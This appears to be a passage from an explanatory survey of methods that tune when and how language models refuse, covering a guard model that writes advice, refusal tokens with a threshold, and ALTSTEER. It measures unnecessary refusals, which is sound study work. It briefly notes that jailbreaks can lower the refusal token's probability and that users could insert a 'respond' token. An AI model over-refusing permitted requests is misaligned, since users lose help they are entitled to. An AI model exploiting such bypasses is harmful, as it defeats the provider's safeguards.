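Huang and colleagues trained the guard on more than 55 public datasets. After the first stage of training, it labeled 97.8% of harmful prompts correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. A second stage with more varied and better balanced examples raised accuracy on harmless prompts to 95.1%, but accuracy on harmful prompts fell to 86.0%. The average of about 90.5% is close to that of WildGuard, which doesn't have to write an explanation.

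To test whether the advice improves answers, the team compared replies from GPT-4o mini with and without it:

| Type of prompt | Better with advice | Better without advice | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | 63.1% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Questions that test honesty | 68.8% | 28.0% | 3.2% |

Both types of prompt are harmless, so these results do not show that advice prevents harmful answers. The claim that advice reduces unnecessary refusals rests on two worked examples, one about romantic fiction and one about reproductive health.

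The guard added a small delay, which was 2% to 3% when 0.1% of prompts were harmful and 8% to 10% when 10% were, depending on the main model. The delay grew because the main model has to process a prompt again when the guard finds a problem. Noisy prompts also trigger advice, so the delay could be longer for a service that receives many of them.

Advice lets the main model give a partial answer, which an ordinary guard can't do. But the model still samples its reply and can ignore the advice, particularly if the prompt contains a jailbreak. For requests for help with weapons, a provider would need another layer that can block the answer.

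### A refusal token with a threshold

Jain and colleagues instead put the adjustable threshold inside the model. They add two tokens to its vocabulary, one that means "refuse" and one that means "respond". In training, every refusal begins with the first token and every ordinary answer with the second, so the model learns to choose whether to refuse before it writes the reply.

When a prompt arrives, the software reads the probability of the refusal token. If that probability is above a threshold T, the software inserts the token, and the model usually continues with a refusal. As with a guard model's verdict, this removes the random draw. A prompt with a refusal-token probability of 0.3 always gets the token at T = 0.2 and never gets it at T = 0.5. The provider can change T without retraining.

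The team tested this on Llama 3 8B with 1,379 prompts, 1,000 of which the model should refuse. Most categories cover requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and only one covers safety. Training with the tokens raised F1 from 91.8% to 94.0%, even without a threshold.

Setting a single threshold of 0.1 for all refusals caught more prompts that the model should refuse, but raised the share of wrongly refused prompts from 13.3% to 22.8%. The team then trained a version with a separate refusal token for each category and lowered the threshold for two categories. Correct refusals rose from about 85% to 90% in one and 94% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

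The tokens also made sampled replies more consistent. Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt. The five were either all refusals or all answers for 87% of prompts with the tokens and 81% without them.

The model still samples the text after the token, and that text does not always match it. In one test, these were the outcomes:

| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
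|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

Many of the 29 mismatches were reasonable. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model said it had none and then summarized the evidence. A provider that wants a constant outcome could send a fixed refusal whenever the probability exceeds T, but users would lose partial answers like this one.

The refusal token adds almost no computation, because the model computes its probability anyway. But the same network produces the token and the answer, so the token is not an independent second layer, and a jailbreak that gets the model to comply will probably also lower the token's probability. The provider must also stop users from inserting the "respond" token. The study provides little evidence about jailbreaks, and the model refused 99.2% of the unsafe prompts in the test even without the tokens.

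*ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to make refusals more useful without changing when the model refuses. It steers the text of a refusal toward an explanation and safer alternatives. An earlier method, SafeSteer, adjusts the model's activations to produce safe content in place of a refusal. ALTSTEER suits a provider that is satisfied with which requests its model refuses but wants the refusals to be more helpful to users.
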